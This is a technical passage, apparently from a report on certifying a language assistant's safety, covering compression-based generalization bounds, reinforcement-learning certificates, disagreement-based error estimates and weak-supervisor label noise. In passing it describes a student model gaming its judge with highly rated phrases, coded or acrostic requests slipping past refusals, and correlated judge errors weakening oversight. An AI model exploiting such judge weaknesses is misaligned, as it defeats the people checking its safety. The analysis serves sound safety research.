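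*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) loosens the constraint on compressed model size by counting tokens instead of documents. For a fixed model, the difference between the expected loss on the next token and the actual loss averages zero, whatever text came before. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences with this property, so every token can count as an example even though tokens depend on one another. With trillions of tokens, the bound can remain informative for models whose compressed size is billions of bits.

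They could therefore certify LLaMA2, a family of Meta models that people used, after compressing the weights to about two bits each. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the limit for the 7-billion-parameter model was 4.28 bits per token, and the limit on its first-guess error was 47.5%. The 70-billion-parameter model had looser limits of 6.39 bits and 58.3% because its description is longer. At two bits per weight, that description amounts to about 0.12 bits per token of data, which adds about 20 points to the model's error limit, compared with about six for the smaller model.

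However, the token-level theorem does not cover new contexts. It bounds the average error over the contexts in the sample if only the next token were drawn again. The paper argues that this quantity is still informative, because an estimate of it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks across four sizes of GPT-2. It also suits applications such as antibody design, where researchers start from known sequences and propose changes. For an assistant, though, the context is the user's request, and the company needs a guarantee for requests not in its sample.

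### Larger models and shorter descriptions

In these results, the larger LLaMA2 model had the weaker certificate. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, asked what happens when the data grow with the model. For a fixed computing budget, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per parameter. At a fixed precision, the description length per token, which they write as $\mathcal{C}$, then stays nearly constant as models grow. Their bound on the loss of the compressed and smoothed model is

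$$R \le \hat R + \mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + \text{quantization gap}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the last term is the loss added by storing the weights at low precision. The loss is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The main term is proportional to $\mathcal{C}$, whereas the whole penalty in the earlier token-level bound was proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$. This makes the penalty much smaller when $\mathcal{C}$ is small.

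In the paper's example, with three bits per parameter, $\mathcal{C}$ is about one ninth. The four added terms are roughly 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which total 1.8 nats per token. Training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives a loss of 11, so the bound is far from vacuous, though the added terms are almost as large as the training loss. In the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved with model size because the variation in the loss and the quantization gap both shrank. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did not compress properly and was left out.

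*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a model's description much shorter by recording a training run instead of the weights. A student model samples pieces of text from its own distribution, and a better-trained teacher selects which one the student trains on next. The receiver can generate the same samples from a shared random seed, so the description needs only the teacher's selections. These take few bits when teacher and student nearly agree, and the description's length does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

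For models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, this takes about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy, and they improved with scale. Producing the code could be prohibitively slow, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its expected length and showed that the real length would stay close to it. Their bounds apply only to the student, not to the teacher.

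All of these bounds are on how well a model predicts ordinary text. An assistant could predict text extremely well and still answer requests for weapons recipes, so the company needs a bound on its own loss, computed for the fine-tuned model.

### Prompts and safety judges

The smallest change to a language model is a change to its prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimized a prompt that asks Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash whether an online comment is hate speech. Their prior comes from a language model, which gives natural-sounding prompts a higher probability and therefore a shorter description. They told this model that the task was hate-speech detection before it scored any prompts, so "Is this hate speech?" takes only about 25 bits to describe.

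Its test error was 11.2%, and the certified limit was 46.8% at 90% confidence. Without the hint, the best prompt they found took 64 bits and had a limit of 88%. A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, took about 120 bits and had a limit above 100%. The authors acknowledge that even their best limit is probably too high to be useful, but they had only 150 to 300 labelled comments. Even with 1,000 examples, keeping the limit within ten percentage points of the training error at 95% confidence would restrict the prompt to 24 bits. Holding out some comments would have given a lower limit. If the best prompt had matched its training error of 13% on 160 fresh comments, the exact binomial limit would have been about 17%.

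The safety judges in Lamb and colleagues' study had the opposite problem. On BeaverTails, their standard LoRA adapters needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, far too many for a useful limit even with 300,567 examples. The shortest adapters, which gave the limits of about 17% to 23% mentioned earlier, raised the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 points. On a dataset that size, a 600-bit adapter would add less than three points to the limit. The 17% to 23% limits therefore come mostly from the judges' measured disagreement with the labels, which tighter mathematics would hardly reduce.

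### Certifying a model trained by reinforcement learning

A judge gives a verdict on a fixed input, whereas an assistant writes its own answers, which may differ each time. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) handles the assistant's case. With verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code, and the model learns to produce answers that pass. The paper gives a lower bound on average reward, which equals accuracy when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

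The difficulty is that the answers in the sample depend on the model. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before the data are drawn, but here part of the data does not exist until the model generates it. Zhu and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-max trick, which moves the randomness out of the model. At each step the model gives every token $v$ a score $\ell_v$, called a logit. Instead of sampling from the resulting probabilities, one adds an independent random number $\xi_v$ from a standard Gumbel distribution to each score and takes the largest:

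$$y = \arg\max_v\left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau}+\xi_v\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how varied the answers are. Sampling with Gumbel noise picks each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the token "refuse" scores 1.10 higher than "answer", the only alternative. Ordinary sampling chooses "refuse" 75% of the time and "answer" 25% of the time. With Gumbel noise, "answer" is chosen only when its random number exceeds the one for "refuse" by more than 1.10, which also happens 25% of the time.

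The noise can be drawn before anyone chooses a model. A prompt and its noise then determine each candidate model's answer and reward. The pair therefore serves as an ordinary example, and the argument about description lengths still applies.

The model still needs a short description, but training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning works poorly. Zhu and colleagues get around this by using the fact that the bound doesn't penalize the search for a model. They first train a teacher by adding a standard LoRA adapter to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They then train a student whose answers the teacher scores token by token, a method called on-policy distillation.

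The student's adapter, TinyLoRA, has 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. The final step rounds each number to one of five shared levels and compresses the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. On average the students are 14,796 times more compressible than their teachers, and they keep 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. Removing distillation lowered the certified accuracy by 15 points on average.

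### A worked certificate

Evaluating the student on every training prompt would be slow, so the final bound uses a random subsample. Let $m$ be the number of training prompts, $m_0$ the number in the subsample and $n$ the number of answers generated for each. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's expected reward is at least its average reward on the subsample minus

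$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}+\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This example uses a subsample of 4,096 of the mathematics dataset's 456,285 prompts, with 64 answers each, $\delta=0.05$, and an assumed description of 5,000 bits. The first term is $\sqrt{4.09/8192}\approx 0.022$. The numerator in the second term is $3466+17+4=3487$, so that term is $1.125\times\sqrt{3487/912{,}570}\approx 0.070$. The total penalty is about 0.092, so a student that solves 60% of the sampled problems would have a certified accuracy of at least 50.8% on new problems from the same source.

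With a description of ten million bits, the second term would be 3.1. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the certificate would be vacuous even for a student that solved every problem. Ten million bits is only 1.25 megabytes, which is small for a file of model weights.

The real descriptions differ by domain. The last column below applies the formula to each one.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Penalty (points) |
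|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These penalties agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the students' measured accuracy and the certified minimum. The certified minimums were 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the bounds prove that the students learned something that carries over to new problems. This is a considerable achievement for a model of this size trained on realistic tasks.

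It is less impressive as a way to get a certificate. Each of the two training stages used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), so the great majority of the mathematics prompts played no part in training. If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 of them and generated 64 answers to each, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a penalty of 1.9 points, and they would not have needed to compress the model. They already use this kind of bound when they test a student on a different domain.

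The mathematics results also depend on the base model being independent of the prompts. The problems come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so the base model may have been trained on some of them. A held-out test drawn from the same collection would have the same weakness. The company could avoid it by collecting new requests after the base model was finished.

### What the certificate covers

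The bound applies to the compressed student, but not to the more accurate teacher. A company that deployed the teacher would need a separate argument about how closely the two models agree. They may differ most on unusual cases. When Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compressed GPT-2 models trained on sequences of numbers, the models' recall of random sequences failed much sooner than their recall of sequences that followed a pattern. If an assistant had learned some of its refusals as isolated exceptions, compression might remove those first.

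The guarantee applies to reward averaged over prompts and over repeated answers to the same prompt. An assistant that always handles 95% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest has the same average as one that handles each request correctly 95% of the time. With the second assistant, as with a randomized network, a user may get a failure by repeating a request that was first handled correctly. Zhu and colleagues also say that their bounds fail under a change of domain unless labelled examples from the new domain are available.

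Finally, the reward has to measure what the company cares about. A program that runs unit tests or compares a number with the known answer is usually reliable, though faulty code can pass incomplete tests. No such program exists for "refuses harmful requests", so the company would probably use its smaller model as a judge. The theorem would still hold, because it applies to any fixed rule that scores each answer between 0 and 1, but it would bound only the average score the judge gives.

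Suppose the company trains on its 100,000 requests and gets a student with a 5,000-bit description. The smaller data set raises the penalty from 9.2 to about 17 points. If the judge approves 97% of the sampled answers, the company can certify that the judge would approve at least 80% of answers to new requests. The certificate puts no limit on how many of those approvals are mistakes.

Compression is unlikely to help with this. A habit of opening every answer with a phrase the judge rates highly takes few bits to describe, so a student that exploits its judge can have a short description and a tight bound. Reinforcement learning also searches for answers that earn approval, deserved or not. This can raise the judge's error rate, as it did for the human raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The company would therefore have to measure the judge's error rate on the trained student's answers,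 using labels from a source it trusts more.

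## Estimating error from disagreement between models

Trusted labels are expensive, but unlabelled requests cost the company almost nothing. It could train a second model, run both on many unlabelled requests and count how often their decisions differ. When two models give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the count gives some information about error without trusted labels. How much it gives depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, because the count misses those.

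### From zero to twice the error rate

Suppose both models have an error rate of $\varepsilon$, and let $c$ be the share of requests that both get wrong. On a yes/no question, two wrong models give the same answer. The models therefore disagree only when one is right and the other wrong, and their disagreement is

$$d = 2(\varepsilon - c)$$

The two models disagree on a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the requests if they share no mistakes, so that $c$ is zero, and never disagree if they share every mistake. With more than two possible answers, the models can also disagree when both are wrong, but $2\varepsilon$ is still the maximum because every disagreement requires at least one error.

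The table shows the possibilities for 1,000 requests when each model gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10% in every row.

| Requests both get wrong | Requests on which they disagree | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 180 | 18% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% |
| 90 | 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

If a company finds that two models disagree on 2% of inputs, it can conclude only that their average error rate is at least 1%. A safety certificate requires an upper limit on the error rate, which disagreement alone can't establish.

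The same relation can be written with the correlation $\rho$ between the models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

$$d = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)$$

When errors are rare, disagreement equals the error rate if $\rho$ is slightly below one half, but there is no obvious reason for $\rho$ to have that value.

### The disagreement equality

In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate samples disagree with each other about as often as each one is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks are trained on the same data, although one would expect those networks to agree much more.

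They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and settings until the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly. The two networks in a pair differed only in some source of randomness, such as their starting weights or the order in which they saw the images. These are the averages over 100 networks of one design, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed within a pair | Test error | Disagreement |
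|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement also roughly matched error on harder tasks, where the networks got 50% to 60% of test images wrong, and it tracked even small changes in error between training settings. But when both networks were trained on the same images, disagreement tended to underestimate the true error, which was up to 1.3 times as high. In a safety estimate, underestimating error is more dangerous than overestimating it.

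Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality roughly held except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

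### Why calibration would produce the equality

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Here the "forecast" for an answer is the share of networks that give it, out of all those that training could produce with different random choices. The argument has four steps when applied to the company's assistant.

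1. Group together all requests that a share $q$ of the networks would refuse.
2. Draw two networks at random. The first refuses and the second answers with probability $q(1-q)$, and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on a request in this group with probability $2q(1-q)$.
3. If the networks are calibrated as a collection, a share $q$ of these requests really should be refused. A random network wrongly answers each of those with probability $1-q$, and wrongly refuses each of the others with probability $q$. Its error rate is $q(1-q)+(1-q)q$, which is again $2q(1-q)$.
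4. Disagreement and error match within every group, so they match on average over all requests.

If the ensemble of networks is calibrated, the correct answer is distributed like the answer of one more network drawn at random, so a network differs from the truth as often as it differs from another network. For example, on prompts where 80% of the networks refuse, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 32%.

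Real collections of networks are only roughly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error is at most a particular measure of calibration error. For networks that differed in both data and starting weights, this measure was 4.4 percentage points and the actual gap was 1.2. For networks that differed only in starting weights, the figures were 9.8 and 3.0. But the theorem concerns averages over many networks and does not explain why a single pair gives such a good estimate. They acknowledge this, and that they have no theory of when calibration will hold.

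### The objection from calibration

The argument requires the collection of models to be calibrated on the same inputs used to estimate the error rate. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular, because checking calibration takes labels, and anyone with labels can count the errors directly. They also give a shorter proof, in which expected disagreement equals the collection's prediction of its error rate. The theorem therefore shows only that this prediction is right if the collection is calibrated.

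If a collection of networks is not calibrated, the disagreement between them can be far from their average error. Suppose 70% of the requests in some group should be refused, but only 20% of the networks refuse each one. Two random networks disagree on 32% of these requests, while the average network gets 62% of them wrong.

Calibration could still be a reasonable assumption if it were stable, so Kirsch and Gal tested it on 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the ordinary test images and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On both sets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem therefore gives the least assurance where disagreement is high, which is where a warning would be most useful. Although calibration worsened as disagreement grew, the gap between error and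 disagreement levelled off, and Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures do not account for this.

Weak feedback creates a more basic problem. These experiments used the datasets' own labels, whereas the company's students learn from a smaller model's labels. If that model marks every coded weapons request "answer", students trained on its labels will probably all learn to answer such requests, whatever their starting weights. If coded requests made up 5% of the total, the students would all make the same mistake on that 5%, and their disagreement would not measure it. Such students could be perfectly calibrated to the supervisor's labels while being miscalibrated to the correct ones.

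### Certifying a model through a surrogate

Even a good estimate has no stated probability of being too low, so it can't serve as a certificate. Bazinet and colleagues turn disagreement into a proved bound by giving the two models different roles. The target, $f$, is the network that someone wants to deploy, which is too large for a useful bound of its own. The surrogate, $h$, is a simpler model that already has one, for example from PAC-Bayes or compression. The target can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two differ, so

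$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr[f(x)\neq h(x)]$$

Estimating the last term takes no labels. If the models differ on $k$ of $m$ fresh inputs, the exact binomial formula for test sets gives an upper limit, $\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta)$, on how often they differ in general. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta)$$

Suppose the company has a surrogate with a certified error limit of 5%, and the student disagrees with it on 300 of 10,000 unlabelled requests. The binomial upper limit on their disagreement rate is about 3.3%, so the student's error rate is at most 8.3%. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence. The bound holds regardless of the student's architecture or training, as long as the unlabelled requests were not used to choose either model. But the surrogate's 5% limit must be measured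 with correct labels, not the supervisor's.

Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST and the larger ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. The limits below hold with 99% confidence and are averages over five runs.

| Source of the surrogate's bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random coreset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
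| *Target's measured test error* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

This is a large improvement on earlier bounds for unmodified networks. One, based on dividing the inputs into regions, gave an error bound of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Another, based on the size of the weights, exceeded 100% by many orders of magnitude.

The tightest limits are in effect test-set bounds. The surrogate trains only on a random coreset, which is a randomly chosen part of the labelled data. The rest serves as its test set, so its bound needs no penalty for complexity. Unlike with an ordinary test set, the target can still train on the examples that test the surrogate, but the disagreement term raises the limit on the target's error.

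On CIFAR-10, the surrogate method gave a looser bound than even a small labelled test set would. If the target got six wrong out of 100 labelled images not used to train it, which is about its measured error rate, the exact binomial upper limit at 99% confidence would be about 14%, compared with the surrogate method's 17.36%. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement, and with labels for all of them the limit would be about 6.4%. The surrogate method makes sense only if the company cannot get even a small labelled test set for the target.

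The bound is also loose when the surrogate $h$ is much worse than the target $f$. The two models must disagree on at least a fraction $R(h)-R(f)$ of inputs, so the bound can never fall below $2R(h)-R(f)$. The compression surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.95% and the target had 5.84%, so no amount of data could bring the bound below about 24%. This is because the bound counts every surrogate mistake that the target corrects as a possible target error. As a student improves on a fixed surrogate, the lowest bound it can get therefore rises.

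One remedy is to train the surrogate to imitate the target's answers on the unlabelled inputs. The surrogate then depends on those inputs, so the bound includes the penalty for its description length twice. Bazinet and colleagues tried this on two language models that classify Amazon reviews, using a graded loss with a maximum of 0.18. The bound on the loss was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose measured loss was 0.012, but 0.152 for the larger GPT-2, whose measured loss was 0.010.

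The method works better for showing that a change to a model did little harm. When Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of these review classifiers in four bits, the best versions were certified to disagree with the originals on at most about 2% of inputs, so the error rate could have risen by at most about two percentage points. A company could use the same argument to deploy a teacher after certifying its compressed student, but only for yes/no decisions, because the theorem does not yet cover generated text.

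### Disagreement discrepancy

The surrogate bound assumes that the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as future ones and that the surrogate's certificate holds there too. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, consider the case where the company has labels for an old distribution $S$ but only unlabelled inputs from a new one, $T$. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two labelling rules as the amount by which their disagreement is higher on the new inputs:

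$$\Delta(h,h') = \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]$$

If $y^*$ is the rule that always gives the correct label, then $\Delta(h,y^*)$ is exactly the increase in the model's error rate. Nobody can compute it without labels from $T$. Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a critic, a second classifier that tries to agree with the model on $S$ and disagree with it as much as possible on $T$. The critic is a linear function of the model's own internal features or of its output scores. Their assumption is that the truth is no worse than the critic:

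$$\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$$

Given this, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on $T$ is at most

$$\hat R_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sizes of the two samples. Suppose the student is wrong on 2% of 5,000 old requests, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of those and on 12% of 5,000 new ones. The discrepancy is 11 points and the last term is 3.9 points at 95% confidence, so the limit on the new error rate is 16.9%. If no critic could do better than 2% disagreement on the new requests, the limit would be 6.9%.

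Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image benchmarks with many kinds of shift. Four earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, underestimated the error rate in 70% to 88% of cases. The new limit was too low in about 1% of cases when the critic used output scores, and in none when it used the full features. The new limits were less precise, however, differing from the true error by 15 and 28 points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods.

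The "almost" in the paper's title refers to the assumption, which is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error, so checking it for a particular shift requires labels from that shift. The assumption is more likely to fail when training has pushed the model to represent old and new inputs alike, because the critic then has few differences between them to use. For models trained this way, the version of the bound based on output scores was below the true error in 25% of cases.

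The assumption also seems much less plausible for an assistant under attack. Rosenfeld and Garg justify it partly by noting that nobody chooses the new inputs or their true labels to make the model fail, but people trying to get past a refusal choose their inputs for that purpose. If the student's features represent a weapons request hidden in an acrostic almost exactly like a harmless poem, no linear critic can treat them differently. The discrepancy would then be small even if the student answered every such request.

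### Shared mistakes among language models

The company might hope to avoid shared mistakes by comparing its student with a model from another developer. Several studies have measured how much this helps. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the comparison has to correct for accuracy:

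$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, computed from the probabilities that the models give to each option, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. More capable models had higher $\kappa$, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

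Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a greater overlap on legal questions, where failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

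Wrong answer keys could produce some of this apparent overlap, because models that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in questions that ask for rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

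The figures most relevant to the company are for judges that choose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.44 among six leading commercial models on RewardBench, a standard test for such judges. At that correlation, six judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Their average error rate was 11%, and the formula from the start of this section gives a disagreement of about 11% between two typical judges, so disagreement would happen to match the error rate here. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the error rate was 32% and the correlation 0.41, so the formula gives a disagreement of only 26%.

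Averages over pairs of models also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a group of leading ones got 16 of 480 questions wrong on one mix of benchmarks and 6 of 200 on a harder one, or about 3% each time. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 0.11% and 0.5%. If such questions were yes/no decisions, the models would all give the same wrong answer, so the company would see no disagreement however many of them it compared.

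Shared mistakes also inflate a model's score when another model grades it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

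Less similar models exist. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the error correlation between a leading commercial judge and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were also less accurate on RewardBench, and a weaker model's errors can hide the student's. Suppose the second model is wrong on 15% of requests, independently of the student. A perfect student would disagree with it on 15% of requests, and a student with a 2% error rate would disagree with it on 16.4%. To tell these students apart, the company would have to know the second model's error rate to within about a percentage point, which takes trusted labels. The company could instead compare the student with its supervisor, which is also a weaker model, but the student learned from the supervisor's labels, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

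## From agreement with a weak supervisor to true error

A certificate computed from the smaller model's labels bounds how often the student disagrees with that model, not the student's true error. Simple arithmetic relates the two and shows how far apart they can be.

### The triangle inequality

Write $h$ for the student, $s$ for the supervisor, $d$ for the share of requests on which they disagree and, as before, $c$ for the share that both get wrong. The earlier formula for disagreement assumed that both models had the same error rate. Without that assumption it becomes

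$$d = (R(h)-c)+(R(s)-c),\qquad\text{or}\qquad R(h) = d - R(s) + 2c$$

The company can estimate $d$ from weak labels, and it may know $R(s)$ from an earlier audit of the smaller model. It doesn't know $c$, but $c$ has limits. The two models cannot both be wrong more often than the supervisor is, so $c$ is at most $R(s)$. Every supervisor mistake that the student avoids is a disagreement, so $c$ is also at least $R(s)-d$, and it cannot be negative. Putting these limits into the formula gives

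$$|d-R(s)| \le R(h) \le d+R(s)$$

This is the triangle inequality, with rates of disagreement in place of distances. The upper bound is the surrogate bound again, with the supervisor as the surrogate. If the student disagrees with the supervisor on 2% of requests and the supervisor is wrong on 10%, the student's true error is between 8% and 12%. The table shows how each of these limits can occur for 1,000 requests, of which the supervisor gets 100 wrong and the student disagrees with it on 20.

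| Where the student departs from the supervisor | Mistakes copied | New mistakes | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the supervisor is wrong | 80 | 0 | 8% |
| Equally often where it is right and wrong | 98 | 18 | 11.6% |
| Only where the supervisor is right | 100 | 20 | 12% |

The lower end is a problem for anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence of safety. A student that disagrees with this supervisor on only 2% of requests must have a true error of at least 8%. A student with a true error of 1% would have to disagree on at least 9% of requests. When the supervisor is imperfect, a very low upper bound on disagreement means that the student cannot be much better than its supervisor.

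More weak labels cannot remove the uncertainty caused by the supervisor's own errors. If the student disagrees with 20 of 1,000 fresh weak labels, the exact binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate $d$ is about 2.9% at 95% confidence. Adding the supervisor's 10% error rate gives a limit of 12.9% on the student's true error. With 2,000 disagreements out of 100,000, these limits fall to about 2.1% and 12.1%. With unlimited weak labels they would reach 2% and 12%, but the student's true error could still be anywhere from 8% to 12%.

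### Random label flips

Weak labels are enough in one case, described in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). In the paper's example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whom inspectors have searched, but the inspectors occasionally miss a hidden stash or blame an innocent traveller. Each label is assumed to be wrong with the same probability $\rho$, below one half, independently of the traveller and of every other label.

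A student can then disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is correct and the student is wrong, which happens with probability $(1-\rho)R(h)$, or the label is wrong and the student is right, which happens with probability $\rho(1-R(h))$. Adding these gives

$$d = \rho+(1-2\rho)\,R(h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(h)=\frac{d-\rho}{1-2\rho}$$

If the supervisor flips 10% of labels at random and the student disagrees with 12% of fresh ones, the student's true error is $0.02/0.8 = 2.5\%$. The triangle inequality alone would allow anything from 2% to 22%. But the correction is sensitive to the flip rate $\rho$. If $\rho$ were 8%, the same disagreement would mean a true error of 4.8%.

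Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random flips also leave the ranking of models unchanged on average. The model with the lowest true error therefore has the lowest expected disagreement with the weak labels, so collecting more of them helps to find it. If a million candidates include the correct rule, his version of Angluin and Laird's theorem requires about 22,000 labels to pick one with a true error below 5% when 10% of labels are flipped, and about 350,000 when 40% are. The flip rate $\rho$ can be estimated from the same data, because the correct rule is expected to disagree with a share $\rho$ of the labels and no other candidate is expected to disagree with fewer.

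*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows the supervisor's two kinds of mistake to have different rates. For example, the supervisor might mark "answer" on a random 20% of the requests that should be refused, and "refuse" on a random 5% of those that should be answered. The paper replaces the usual loss with a corrected one whose average over the random flips equals the true loss. With these error rates, when the student answers a request, its corrected loss is 1.27 if the weak label is "refuse" and −0.07 if it is "answer". If the request should have been refused, the average is $0.8\times1.27-0.2\times0.07 = 1$, the true loss for a mistake. If the student was right to answer, the average is zero.

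The average corrected loss on fresh weak labels is therefore an unbiased estimate of true error, and Hoeffding's inequality turns it into a certificate. The only drawback is that the corrected losses cover a wider range, from −0.27 to 1.27, which raises the margin for 1,000 labels from 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, models trained by their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the training labels corrupted. In practice, the researchers did not need to know the flip rates because they could tune them like any other training setting, but a certificate requires the rates, or at least proven limits on them.

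### Systematic mistakes

The 2% disagreement in the first example could not occur if the supervisor's mistakes were random. A student can't predict random flips, so if 10% of labels are flipped at random, it should disagree with at least 10% of fresh labels. A student that disagrees with only 2% must have learned to reproduce most of the supervisor's mistakes, which means those mistakes follow a pattern.

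This is to be expected when the supervisor is a model. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains that no separate process corrupts the labels. Some inputs get the wrong label every time, which rules out the noise models above. Massart noise, a more flexible model, gives each input its own flip rate, but Diochnos defines it with every rate below one half. That excludes a supervisor that always wrongly marks a certain coded request "answer", because its flip rate on that request is 100%.

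Asking the supervisor to label the same request again doesn't help either. If each label were wrong with an independent 10% probability, a majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, but a supervisor that cannot decode a request gives the same wrong label three times. People make systematic mistakes as well, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on human labels can learn to imitate those mistakes.

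Using the random-flip formula anyway would be dangerous, because its answer is near the optimistic end of the range. For the student that disagrees with 12% of labels from a supervisor that is wrong on 10%, the formula gives a true error of 2.5%, which assumes that the student gets nearly all of the mislabelled requests right. If the student instead copied all the supervisor's mistakes and made its own on another 12% of requests, its true error would be 22%.

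### Two truths, one certificate

A short argument shows that no formula can extract the true error from the same data without a further assumption.

Suppose 10% of requests are in a code that the supervisor cannot read, and the supervisor marks them all "answer". In world A the coded requests are for weapons recipes, which the student should refuse, and in world B they are harmless puzzles. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including the text of the requests and all the weak labels. A student that answers the coded requests and handles all others correctly has a true error of 10% in world A and zero in world B.

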